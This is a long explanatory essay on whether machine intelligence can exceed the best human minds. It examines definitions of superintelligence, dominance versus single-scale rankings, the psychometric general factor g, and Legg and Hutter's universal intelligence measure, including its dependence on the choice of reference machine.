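# Can Machine Intelligence Exceed the Best Human Minds? Science, Philosophy, the Arts and the Limits of a Single Scale

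## What it would mean to exceed the best human minds

Superintelligence is the usual name for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all fields of interest, such as number theory, ethics and poetry. The idea is about as old as the electronic computer. Alan Turing warned in 1951 that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do, as the AI researcher Yorick Wilks recalled in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019), and people have argued ever since about whether that could happen and what would follow. Those arguments depend on what would have to be true of a machine for it to exceed the best human minds. Many writers assume that all minds can be ranked on a single scale. Others think no such scale exists. If they are right, whether it still makes sense to talk of exceeding human intelligence depends on what "exceeding" means.

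### Good's and Bostrom's definitions

The mathematician I. J. Good, a colleague of Turing, gave the definition that most later discussion builds on. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; usually dated to 1965 by later writers) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the newer term "superintelligence" its standard meaning in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defining it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*).

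Both definitions compare machines with people field by field (Bostrom says "domain"), and neither mentions a quantity called intelligence. Good's machine has to beat the best chess player at chess and the best poet at poetry, so it has to surpass a combination of abilities that no living person has. Bostrom's wording is looser. "Virtually all" lets the machine fall short in a few fields, "of interest" leaves open which fields count, and "humans" could mean almost anyone.

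His other wordings close that last gap. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) required a superintelligence to be far cleverer than "the best human brains" in nearly all fields, and he counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among them. Wilks quotes another definition from the 2014 book, outperforming "the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains", which Bostrom concedes is vague. "Many" is much weaker than "virtually all", but requiring more than one domain still matters because, as Wilks explains, computers have long outdone people in single narrow fields, from arithmetic to chess.

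Bostrom's definition goes field by field, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel think he still assumes at least a rough ranking of all minds. As evidence, they quote a passage in which he describes AI as far below the human baseline "on any reasonable metric of general intellectual ability", then imagines it reaching parity with that baseline and later with the combined capability of humanity. That seems a fair reading of the passage, but his definition doesn't depend on such a ranking.

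### Ranking, dominance and winning most fields

Someone who expects machines to exceed us may be making any of three claims. The single-scale claim is that one measure ranks all minds, allowing ties, and that the machine ranks above every human. The dominance claim needs no such measure. It holds that the machine is at least as good as the best human in every field considered, and better in at least one. The most-fields claim is only that the machine exceeds the best human in most of the fields that matter, even if it is worse in the rest. Good's definition is a strong form of the dominance claim. Bostrom's lies somewhere between dominance and most fields, depending on how many exceptions "virtually" allows.

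A single scale puts minds in a total order, whereas dominance gives only a partial order. In both kinds of order, if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. A total order also ranks every pair of items, while a partial order can leave some pairs unranked. (Strictly, a ranking that lets two different minds tie is a "total preorder", but the difference doesn't matter here.)

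Take three invented profiles, a profile being a list of scores, one for each field:

| | Number theory | Ethics | Poetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematician | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Poet | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Machine | 9 | 7 | 9 |

The machine dominates the mathematician because it is equally good at number theory and better in every other field. It also dominates the poet. But neither the mathematician nor the poet dominates the other, because each is better in at least one field.

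Anyone who wants a total order can still make one by weighting the fields and adding up the scores. With equal weights, the poet leads the mathematician by 19 to 17. If number theory counts double, the mathematician leads by 26 to 23. Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe the general method, which is to sort mental work into types of task, weight the types, score a system on each and combine the results, perhaps with a rule that gross incompetence at something important lowers the total. They argue that for any figure one such model yields, another model that is about as plausible will yield a very different one.

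That objection counts against any attempt to rank the mathematician and the poet, but not against ranking the machine in the table ahead of both, since its total is higher under any positive weights. For weighted totals, one profile dominates another if and only if it has the higher total under every set of positive weights. So a person can deny that intelligence has a single scale and still consistently accept that some machine exceeds every human.

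If the machine is less impressive, some of these claims can be true while others are false. If its poetry score drops from 9 to 8, it no longer dominates the poet, but it still wins two of the three fields and has the higher total on most weightings. Poetry would have to count more than six times as much as each of the other fields for the poet to have the higher total. If the machine instead scores 8, 5 and 8, its total with equal weights is 21, above both people, so on that scale it is the most intelligent of the three. But in each field, one of the two people scores higher, so a machine could top a single scale as a very good all-rounder and still have nothing to teach the best person in any field.

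Dominance also gets harder to achieve as the list of fields grows. If two minds are equally likely to be ahead in each field, and the fields are independent, the chance that one mind is ahead in all of them is one in four with three fields and one in 512 with ten. Human abilities are not independent, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a "general factor", and the stronger it is, the less the choice of weights matters. How far a single scale misleads therefore depends partly on measured correlations between abilities, and those found in people may not hold for machines.

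### Who is ahead, and by how much

Good wrote "far surpass" and Bostrom "greatly exceeds". Both phrases refer to the size of a gap, which an ordinal scale does not show because it records only order. In a race, for example, the winner may have finished a second before the runner-up, or an hour. The finishing places could be replaced with any other labels in the same order without losing information. On an interval scale, equal differences mean the same thing everywhere. In degrees Celsius, the step from 10 to 20 is the same size as the step from 20 to 30.

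Even on an interval scale, where the units are equal, it isn't meaningful to call one value twice another. Twenty degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as ten, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Ratios need a zero that marks the absence of the thing measured, as length and duration have. "Twice as intelligent" therefore requires both equal units and a true zero of intelligence, and there is no agreed candidate for that zero.

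Dominance, by contrast, needs only a ranking within each field. If the three poetry scores in the table changed from 3, 9 and 9 to 1, 50 and 50, the machine would still dominate both people. The weighted totals would change, because adding scores from different fields assumes that a point in poetry is worth a definite number of points in number theory.

Predictions about the growth of intelligence depend on the stronger kind of scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that intelligence can't grow exponentially unless intelligences have a linear order. An order alone isn't enough, because stretching or squeezing the vertical axis can turn an exponential curve into a straight line without changing the order. Bostrom's equation for the rate at which machine intelligence would rise has the same problem. It divides the effort applied ("optimization power") by the difficulty of making progress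 ("recalcitrance"). Wilks calls the equation decorative rather than quantitative. That is a little harsh, since the equation is a way to organise one's thoughts, but he is right that it isn't quantitative, because it gives a rate of change without units.

Some aspects of mental work do have units. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the third chapter of Bostrom's book, sets out his three forms of superintelligence: one that thinks faster, one that consists of many smaller intellects working together, and one that does intellectual work which humans in practice can't do at all. Speed is easy to multiply. The guide suggests that a person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner than one. According to the guide, there is no obvious way to multiply quality of thought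 by a factor. Speed is also a poor measure of quality. Wilks notes that very fast calculators have existed for decades and no one considers them intelligent.

"Far" sometimes has a definite meaning within a single field. In chess, a player with an Elo rating 400 points above an opponent's has an expected score of about 91 per cent, whether the two are beginners or masters. Poetry has no scale as settled as this. In some activities "far" does not apply at all. Noughts and crosses always ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake, so no machine can surpass a careful child at it. Good's phrase "all the intellectual activities", taken literally, would therefore rule out every possible machine. Bostrom's "virtually all" and "of interest" avoid this problem.

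The current argument is mostly about large language models, which are AI systems that developers train to predict text and then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT is the best-known product built on them. Researchers usually score these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and report the percentage that a system gets right. These percentages are mostly not an interval scale, though they look like one. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, 80 of them easy. Two systems solve all the easy tasks, but the first solves 4 of the 20 hard ones and the second solves 16, so they score 84 and 96 per cent. If the easy tasks are removed, the same systems score 20 and 80 per cent. The order stays the same, but the gap and the ratio between the scores depend on which tasks the benchmark includes.

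A score can also come from something other than the ability people care about. Wilks attributes the success of Watson, the IBM system that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, largely to the buzzer, because Watson didn't have to wait, as human contestants do, for a signal to get from brain to hand.

### Which humans

The best individual in each field is only one possible human standard. Writers also measure machines against the average adult, a whole research community, or people equipped with their tools, and they often switch between these standards without saying so. The choice can change the result. A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than the average adult, the best mental calculator alive, or a hall full of clerks with pencils, but it is roughly equal to a person using another calculator.

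Much talk of "human-level" AI uses the average adult as the standard. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote a 2025 Google DeepMind statement that describes artificial general intelligence as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", where "humans" seems most likely to mean ordinary people. They also cite work from 2024 in which language models scored above the human average on IQ tests. They deny that this establishes human-level general intelligence, because skill at IQ puzzles may go along with a wider set of abilities in people, but there is no guarantee that it does in a machine. They also complain that the standard moves. Mastery of chess looked like a pinnacle of human intellect until programs achieved it.

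Comparing machines with the best individual instead of the average adult raises the standard far more in some fields than in others. Most adults write no poetry and prove no theorems, so a machine can beat the average in those fields and still be far from matching anyone whose work lasts. Limiting the comparison to the "best *current* human minds" also excludes Newton and Shakespeare. That may matter little in physics, where the living have inherited Newton's results, but it could matter a great deal in poetry.

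A research community is a stricter standard than an individual in some fields and an easier one in others. Bostrom denied in 1998 that companies or the scientific community count as superintelligences. They can do things that no single person can, but they are not intellects, and in many fields they do much worse than one human brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". Neither a community nor a gifted individual dominates the other, as with the mathematician and the poet in the table. A machine might outdo every living biologist and still discover less in a year than all of them together, or the reverse.

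Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has used two standards that differ in this way. According to Fortune (2025), he said in September 2025 that AI making "scientific discoveries that humans cannot make on their own" would start to feel like something one could properly call superintelligence. Windows Central reported that he said on another occasion that superintelligence would seem to him to have arrived if the world's rate of scientific progress tripled, or perhaps rose tenfold, and the gains then compounded each year.

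Neither the remark about discoveries nor the remark about pace is equivalent to Bostrom's 2014 definition. A system that made one discovery beyond human reach but was hopeless at ethics and poetry would satisfy the remark about discoveries and fail Bostrom's definition. The remark about pace concerns the output of a community, so a million copies of a competent but unremarkable researcher might satisfy it even if no copy had an idea beyond the reach of a good human scientist. Bostrom's book does allow for a superintelligence made of many smaller intellects, but that claim is about the group and doesn't put any single member above the best human.

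Altman's phrase "on their own" raises the question of tools. Human intellectual work has depended on paper, libraries and instruments for centuries, so a mathematician without them poorly represents mathematics. Wilks quotes Bostrom's suggestion that a question-answering system extended to hold roughly the Library of Congress, knowing much more than any human and thinking vastly faster, would be at least "weakly superintelligent". That is perhaps true compared with a scholar working from memory, but a scholar with a library card and a good search engine has access to the same books, which reduces the machine's advantage to speed and whatever it can do with what it has read.

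If the tools a person is permitted to use include the machine itself, the machine can never exceed the person, however good it becomes, because the person can always copy its answer. A usable test therefore has to limit the person to tools from a fixed date, for example by comparing a mathematician using the software of 2020 with a machine from 2026.

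## The view that intelligence is one general ability

The best evidence for ranking people on a single scale is that those who score high on one mental test tend to score high on others, even when the tests seem to have nothing in common. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and many explain it by a general ability that every test draws on to some degree. If they are right, this ability accounts for much of the difference between strong and weak performers in almost any field, and a machine with more of it than any human should do better than us at nearly everything.

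### From Spearman to Carroll

The English psychologist Charles Spearman described the pattern in 1904 in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*. His clearest figures came from a preparatory school that trained boys for Harrow. He had their examination rankings in four subjects, which he adjusted for age, and he tested how small a difference in pitch each boy could hear. For the 22 boys who took music lessons, he also had a ranking in music.

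| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

A correlation of 1 means two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means one doesn't help predict the other. All fifteen correlations here are positive. Oddly, music correlates less with pitch (0.40) than with Classics (0.63).

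A single factor fits this table well. A subject's loading is its correlation with the factor. If two subjects share only this factor, the correlation between them should equal the product of their loadings. Later calculations from the table give Classics a loading of 0.96 and maths 0.75. Their product is 0.72, close to the correlation of 0.70 that Spearman recorded.

After correcting for measurement error, he concluded that the general element in intelligence was identical to the general element in telling sensations apart, a stronger claim than data from a few dozen children could support. One of his formulas gave correlations of 1.01 and 1.04, though a correlation can't exceed 1. He also found an exception to his rule. The element common to two Latin subjects overlapped only 74 per cent with the element common to two French subjects, so each language had something of its own beyond the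 general factor.

Clusters like these multiplied as psychologists gave people larger sets of tests. In 1938 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed seven "primary mental abilities" instead of one general ability, among them number, space, memory and verbal comprehension. He objected that a single score loses information, since two people with opposite strengths can have the same total. That is true, but his seven abilities turned out to correlate with one another, so a general factor reappeared at a higher level. *Constructive replication of the visual–perceptual-image rotation model in Thurstone's (1941) battery* (Johnson and Bouchard, 2005) found that a model with a general factor at the top fitted 60 of Thurstone's own tests.

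John Carroll, another American psychologist, developed this compromise into the standard account in 1993. As Floyd (2013) describes it, Carroll analysed more than 460 data sets and arranged abilities in three levels, with many narrow skills at the bottom, broader abilities in the middle and one general factor, g, at the top. Psychologists later merged his scheme with the work of Raymond Cattell and John Horn, who had separated fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) from acquired knowledge. According to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024), the current Cattell-Horn-Carroll model has about 16 broad abilities.

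### What g accounts for

Psychologists often report the strength of g as a share of variance, meaning a share of the differences between people's scores. A simple case shows where the figure comes from. Suppose that k tests all correlate with one another at r, and give each test a variance of 1, so that the total is k. The single weighted sum that captures the most variance, called the first principal component, then weights all the tests equally. Each row of the correlation table adds up to 1 + (k − 1)r, which is the variance this component takes. Its share is therefore

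(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

Human tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, according to Ilić and Gignac. At a correlation of 0.5, the formula puts the first component's share of the variance at 75 per cent for two tests and 55 per cent for ten. The share falls towards the average correlation as the battery grows, and even ten unrelated tests would give 10 per cent, so a high share from a short battery means little. Spearman's six measures, which correlate at 0.61 on average, give about 68 per cent.

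*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives the usual range for large human test batteries as 40 to 60 per cent. Ilić and Gignac give 40 to 50 per cent for the general factor. Different methods may explain part of the difference, because a factor model that first removes what is specific to each test gives a share of exactly r in the simple case.

Johnson and Bouchard (2005) report that Cattell and Horn rejected general intelligence mainly because they expected different test batteries to produce different general factors. Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004) tested this in *Just one g* with 436 adults, most of them twins reared apart or the twins' relatives and spouses. The participants took 42 tests from three batteries, designed by different psychologists with different ideas of intelligence. The general factors extracted from the three batteries correlated with one another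 at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00.

*Still just 1 g* (2008) replicated the result in a very different group, 500 Dutch seamen who took five batteries with few verbal tests and many tests of perception and dexterity. The general factors from these batteries correlated at 0.95 or more, except when one came from a battery of just four similar puzzles, where the correlation fell as low as 0.77. A narrow battery can therefore still give a distorted g.

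The omissions from all three batteries matter more for the arts. *Just one g* left out tests of originality and drawing to save time, and a test of aesthetic judgement as not directly relevant to cognitive ability. It kept some tests of inventiveness, such as thinking up new uses for objects. Johnson and colleagues also stress that g accounts for perhaps half the variance in mental ability and that the rest isn't just noise, because specific strengths show up reliably across batteries.

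General ability also predicts achievement outside intelligence tests. Kaufman and colleagues (2012) compared a general factor from cognitive tests with one from tests of reading, writing and maths, using two samples of 2,520 and 4,969 young people. The two factors correlated at 0.83 on average. The young people took both kinds of test at much the same age, but Deary and colleagues (2007) followed more than 70,000 English children and found a correlation of 0.81 between general ability at 11 and overall examination performance at 16. General ability is less closely linked to job performance. Sackett and colleagues (2022) cut the standard estimate of that correlation from about 0.5 to about 0.3. A correlation of 0.3 would account for roughly a tenth of the differences in performance between workers.

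### A statistic or a cause

None of this shows that g exists in the mind or brain. Krakauer separates psychometric g, a statistical summary of correlations, from psychological g, a capacity that causes them. Spearman thought of the cause as mental energy, and later candidates include the speed of neural processing and a network linking the frontal and parietal regions of the brain. In 1904 Spearman had been more careful, writing of a common "Function (or group of Functions)", and the words in brackets are compatible with the views of most of his later critics.

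The English psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a positive manifold, the pattern of positive correlations among mental tests, can arise without any general ability. Suppose that the mind has 100 processes, that a person's strength in each is independent of their strength in the others, and that each test score is the sum of 50 processes picked at random. Two tests will share about 25 processes. If each process has a variance of 1, each score has a variance of 50, of which about 25 is shared, so the tests correlate at about 25/50, or 0.5. The overlap varies by chance but is usually between 20 and 30 processes, which gives a correlation between 0.4 and 0.6.

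In ten tests like these, the first component would account for about 55 per cent of the variance, much as it does in human tests. Yet no process in the example is general, since each is used in only about half the tests. McFarland reached a similar conclusion in *A single g factor is not necessary to simulate positive correlations*, using computer simulations with several independent abilities.

Thomson's theory also explains why different batteries give the same g. If every test in two batteries of 14 tests correlates with every other at 0.45, the two total scores will correlate at 0.92, and this correlation approaches 1 as tests are added to both batteries. The near-perfect agreement in *Just one g* is strong evidence that g is a stable summary, but both sides would expect this agreement.

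The weakness of Thomson's account is that it doesn't specify the processes involved. Process overlap theory, which Kovacs and Conway (2016) proposed in *Process Overlap Theory* as a modern successor to that account, partly specifies them. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, identify the widely shared processes as those of executive attention, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions. People use these processes in tests of all kinds, so scores on different tests correlate. Burgoyne and colleagues (2022) explain that similar tests form clusters because they also share specialised processes. On this theory, weak attention can hold a person back on both verbal and spatial puzzles, however good their specialised skills are.

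Kovacs and Conway (2019) argue that IQ summarises specific abilities and doesn't reflect an underlying general one. On this view, IQ is like a cost-of-living index, which is useful and can be accurate but doesn't cause the price of bread.

A third explanation is that the correlations arise during development. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006) propose mutualism, in which mental processes that start out unrelated help one another to develop. For example, a child with a large vocabulary learns more from reading, and reading enlarges the vocabulary. In their model, each process grows towards its own limit, with a boost from the others. With only two processes, each might end up at its own limit plus a quarter of the other's final level. If the limits are uncorrelated and vary equally, the final levels then correlate at 0.47.

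Evidence on mutualism is mixed. If processes become linked as they grow, g ought to strengthen through childhood. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) looked for this in 5,200 people aged two and a half to 90. It found only a slight rise up to about age ten, and most or all of that seemed to come from differences in how many tests each age group took. In mutualism's favor, Rogier Kievit and colleagues (2017) twice tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 and found that those with better vocabulary gained more in reasoning, and vice versa.

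If g has a single cause, engineers might be able to raise it in a machine and improve every ability at once. If mutualism is right, the correlations between abilities come from how children develop, and a machine that learns differently may lack them.

### Gardner's separate intelligences

Howard Gardner, an American psychologist, made a more radical objection in *Frames of Mind* (1983). He argued for seven largely independent intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical and bodily intelligence, understanding of other people, and understanding of oneself. He later added an eighth, knowledge of the natural world. He relied less on test scores than on studies of prodigies, people with one isolated talent, and brain injuries that destroy one ability and spare others. He said that ordinary tests assess every ability through language and logic.

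Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon (2006) tested the theory by giving 200 adults two tests for each of the eight intelligences. They found a large general factor. Tests of language, logic, space, nature and understanding others loaded heavily on it. Other tests had lower loadings, especially those of bodily skill.

So Gardner seems to be wrong about most of the intellectual abilities on his list and closer to right about movement and music. Spearman estimated that, after correction for error, the general factor accounted for about half the differences between boys in musical talent, against 99 per cent in Classics. The brain injuries don't refute g either, because an injury can destroy one ability and spare another even if people who are good at one tend to be good at the other.

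### The most able people

Most of these studies describe ordinary people, whereas superintelligence concerns the best. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, an American project that has followed gifted children for decades, suggests that differences in ability affect achievement even within the top 1 per cent, which begins at an IQ of about 135. Psychologists once suspected that differences above roughly that level mattered little. The project's researchers gave 13-year-olds a university entrance test, since tests for their own age were too easy to separate them. Children in the top quarter of the top 1 per cent went on to earn more doctorates and patents than those in the bottom quarter.

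But the kind of ability also matters. Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow (2007) followed 2,409 of these children for more than 25 years. Total scores helped to predict who would achieve something creative, and the gap between maths and verbal scores helped to predict the kind of achievement. Those stronger in maths were more likely to hold a patent, while those stronger in verbal ability were more likely to publish a novel.

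There is also evidence that g is weaker among the most able people, though it does not disappear. Douglas Detterman and Mark Daniel (1989) divided people into groups by ability and found that tests correlated up to twice as strongly in the least able group as in the most able. One explanation, from process overlap theory, is that able people rarely run into limits of attention, so their specialised skills decide how well they do. Some of the pattern may be an artefact, because tests that are too easy or too hard for a group can distort the correlations.

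Even if it does not weaken, a correlation of 0.5 between two tests means that someone who is one in a million on one will on average be only about one in a hundred on the other, if scores follow a bell curve. Spearman noticed something similar in his preparatory school, where the best musician was "far from standing high intellectually". The best mathematician and the best poet alive are therefore almost certainly different people, even if g is real and has a single cause.

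### Why g cannot place a machine

Psychologists calculate g from differences within a population. If every person gained ten points on every test, the correlations between tests would stay the same, and so would each person's standing on g. An ability that everyone has to the same degree contributes nothing to g. Understanding a simple spoken sentence, for example, is a large part of human intelligence, but nearly every adult can do it, so psychologists learn almost nothing about who has more g by testing it.

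Other populations have their own general factors. Ilić and Gignac cite findings in orangutans, dogs and deer, and they and Krakauer report a general factor among language models. These factors have no common unit. Being in the top 1 per cent for canine g doesn't make a dog cleverer than an average person, and ranking first among language models doesn't show how a model compares with people.

One could instead give the machine human tests and weight its scores as psychologists weight ours, but those weights reflect how abilities correlate in people. In *Just one g*, picking out misspelled words had a loading of 0.75 on the general factor, higher than the 0.67 for Raven's matrices, a well-known test of abstract reasoning. People who spell well tend to have other abilities too, but a spellchecker would get nearly full marks on the spelling test and could do nothing else in the battery.

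If the machine beats every human on every test, the weights given to the tests don't matter, but g then adds nothing to what we know from the individual scores.

IQ is also limited because it expresses a person's rank. Test publishers convert a person's position among people of the same age into a point on a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15. A score of 130 means roughly the top one in 44, and 160 the top one in 30,000. The top one in eight billion comes out near 195, so that is the highest score the present human population allows. Counting the 100 billion or so people who have ever lived would raise the limit only to about 200. Scores well below these limits are already extrapolations, because publishers calibrate their tests on samples of a few thousand people.

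Ranked against humans, a machine that narrowly beat the best person and one that far surpassed everyone would both come first. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines learning that a future AI has an IQ of 6,455 and remarks that we would have no idea what it could do. On the usual bell curve, one person would score that high in a population whose size is a number with about 39,000 digits.

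## A mathematical measure of intelligence for any agent

IQ and g rank a person against other people, so neither can measure a machine. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed a measure that needs no comparison group. They gathered definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and found a common core, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turned this into a formula that gives a number to anything that acts, whether a person, a dog or a chess program. The result resembles the single scale that psychology could not supply, but it depends on a choice of computer, and nobody has found the right way to make that choice.

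### The formula

The score of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum runs over all environments that a computer program could generate. V(π, μ) is how well the agent does in an environment, and 2^(−K(μ)) is how much that environment counts.

An agent is any rule that picks the next action based on everything that has happened so far. Its score doesn't depend on how it picks. An environment is anything that returns an observation and a reward after each action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many of two coins will land heads and earns a reward if it is right. With fair coins, a guess of one is right half the time, while guesses of zero and two are each right a quarter of the time, so the best agent always guesses one. If the coins are biased, a good agent learns this from the results and adjusts its guess.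 The agent's only goal is to earn rewards, so an environment can test for anything that a program can score.

V is the total reward that the agent can expect. The definition needs a rule for weighing early rewards against late ones. One agent might quickly find a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another earns 0.2 per round for 80 rounds of exploration and 1.0 per round from then on. The first leads by about 90 to 36 after 100 rounds, but the second leads by 936 to about 900 after 1,000. Researchers usually discount later rewards at some fixed rate. To keep an adjustable number out of their definition, Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. Each environment then determines how its rewards are spread over time, and V always lies between 0 and 1.

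K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something on a chosen computer, called the reference machine. A very short program can produce a string of a trillion zeros, but a string of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment that needs ten more bits than another counts about a thousandth as much.

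There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight, and Legg and Hutter use Occam's razor to justify favouring the simple ones. Nearly everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but gives 58 as the fifth. We think 10 is the intelligent answer because its rule is simpler, and a test that rewarded 58 as often as 10 would not favour that kind of judgement.

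Suppose, with invented numbers, that there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 10 bits, and that the third was chess. Their weights would be 1/4, 1/8 and 1/1,024. A chess program with values of 0.1, 0.1 and 1 would score 0.038 in total, while a simple learner with values of 0.6, 0.5 and 0 would score 0.213. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov, below a program that merely records which actions have led to reward and mostly repeats them.

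### A scale for people and machines

Legg and Hutter point out that Υ is a single number that doesn't depend on how other agents perform, so it allows direct comparisons between any two agents. Agents that behave randomly score low. Those that learn, remember more and plan further ahead score progressively higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter had devised earlier, scores highest. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, weights each one by simplicity, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward.

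It is unclear where humans fall on this scale. Legg and Hutter suggest that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for information from human senses. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, mention a related experiment in which people did no better than a simple learning algorithm in small artificial environments with three to nine states. They suspect that such random patterns suit algorithms better than people.

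The weights make this problem worse. They add up to no more than 1, so all but a finite number of environments must share a tiny fraction of the total. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that environments with a complexity of 100 or less almost completely determine the score, although nearly all environments are more complex than that. The exact cut-off depends on the reference machine, but the objection seems right in substance. Legg and Veness say that the framework can express almost any problem, even writing an award-winning novel. But a program that judged novels as a good reader does would have to be very long, so literature would get very little weight. A machine could therefore score higher than every human on Υ and still be worse than us in most of the fields Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers.

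Nobody can compute Υ exactly either, because no program can compute K for every string. If one could, a 10,000-bit program could use it to search through all strings in order and print the first with a complexity above a million bits. But that program would itself be a 10,000-bit description of the string, so the string's complexity could not be above a million. People can only estimate many other useful quantities too, so this limitation is less serious than Υ's dependence on the reference machine.

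### Rigging the reference machine

Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other if it first receives a translation program. If that program is 100 bits long, changing the reference machine changes K by at most about 100 bits. That difference is negligible for a string of a million bits, but it can change the weights by a factor of up to about 2^100, or roughly 10^30.

Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, considers the string of results from a million coin tosses. On an ordinary machine, the probability that a random program prints that exact string is about 2^(−1,000,000). A second machine could print the string whenever its program is the single digit 0, and otherwise drop a leading 1 and run the rest as the ordinary machine would. This machine can still compute everything the ordinary one can, but the probability of the string is now over one half.

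Legg and Hutter knew that a change of reference machine could reorder agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large it could be. They write ξ for the weighting of environments that a reference machine produces, and Υ_ξ for the score under that weighting. (They also discount rewards, which keeps every score between 0 and 1.) Two of their results concern the theoretically best agent and an arbitrary one:

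- If π* is the AIXI agent for ξ, then for any ε > 0, however small, there is another weighting ξ′ with Υ_ξ′(π*) ≤ ε, although the best possible score under ξ′ is at least 1 − ε.
- If π is any computable agent, then for any ε > 0 there is a weighting ξ′ under which π scores within ε of the best possible score.

The proof of the first result uses an environment with a heaven and a hell. Suppose that AIXI's first action is to press the left button. In the new environment, ν, pressing left first leads to a reward of 0 forever, and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. Now take ε = 0.01 and mix the new environment with the old weighting:

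ξ′ = 0.99ν + 0.01ξ

Every environment that had some weight before still has some, as the theory requires. AIXI presses left, so it gets nothing from ν and its new score is 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × Υ_ξ(π*). Even if its old score was 0.9, its new one is 0.009. An agent that presses right once and then does nothing useful gets 0.99 × 1 plus a hundredth of its old score. If its old score was 0.2, its new one is 0.992. No agent with a definite first move can score between 0.01 and 0.99. Agents that make the same first move keep their old ranking, with the gaps between their scores reduced to a hundredth of their former size, but any agent that presses right first now outscores any agent that presses left first.

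For the second result, Leike and Hutter use an environment that behaves like the ordinary mixture as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever deviates, its rewards stop forever. With enough weight on this environment, deviating is worthwhile only when π can expect almost no reward, so no agent can beat π by more than a tiny amount. They point out that π could be the policy of doing nothing.

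### Why no agent wins everywhere

Comparing agents by dominance, with environments in place of fields, requires no weights, but it cannot rank any agent above another if the set of environments includes all computable ones. Leike and Hutter's Theorem 18 shows that every agent is then Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent dominates it.

The proof gives each agent a "buddy environment". Suppose some rival dominates agent A. There must be a first point at which the two receive the same history and choose differently, because otherwise they would earn the same everywhere. For example, both might press left three times, and then on the fourth round A presses left again while the rival presses right. The buddy environment replays the same observations and rewards for the first three rounds, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the fourth press was left and 0 forever if it was right. A now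 earns more than the rival, which contradicts the assumption that the rival dominates.

This environment is easy to compute because it only has to store a short history and one action. It doesn't need a copy of A, so the proof works even for agents that no computer could run. The argument applies to any pair of agents, so no agent can dominate another in every possible environment. For example, AIXI doesn't dominate an agent that always presses left, and no machine could dominate a person or a fly.

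The theorem also explains why the rankings are so fragile. If two agents earn different rewards in at least one environment, each has a buddy environment in which it beats the other. Either agent can therefore be ranked higher by putting nearly all the weight on its buddy environment.

### The search for a natural machine

A computer that has a million coin tosses built in, or that punishes one opening move forever, is plainly unnatural, so one could reply that nobody would choose it as a reference machine. Leike and Hutter accept that the machines in their own proofs are unnatural, but it is hard to say in general what makes a machine natural.

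Müller tried to do so by asking how easily computers imitate one another. His rigged machine needs only one bit to imitate the ordinary one, but the ordinary machine needs the whole million-bit string to imitate the rigged one. He imagined a random walk in which each computer receives random bits that may turn it into an imitation of another. If the share of time the walk spent at each computer settled to a fixed value, that share would measure how natural the computer was. But Müller showed that it does not settle by constructing an endless chain of computers, each very likely to lead to the next, so the walk can continue along the chain and never return.

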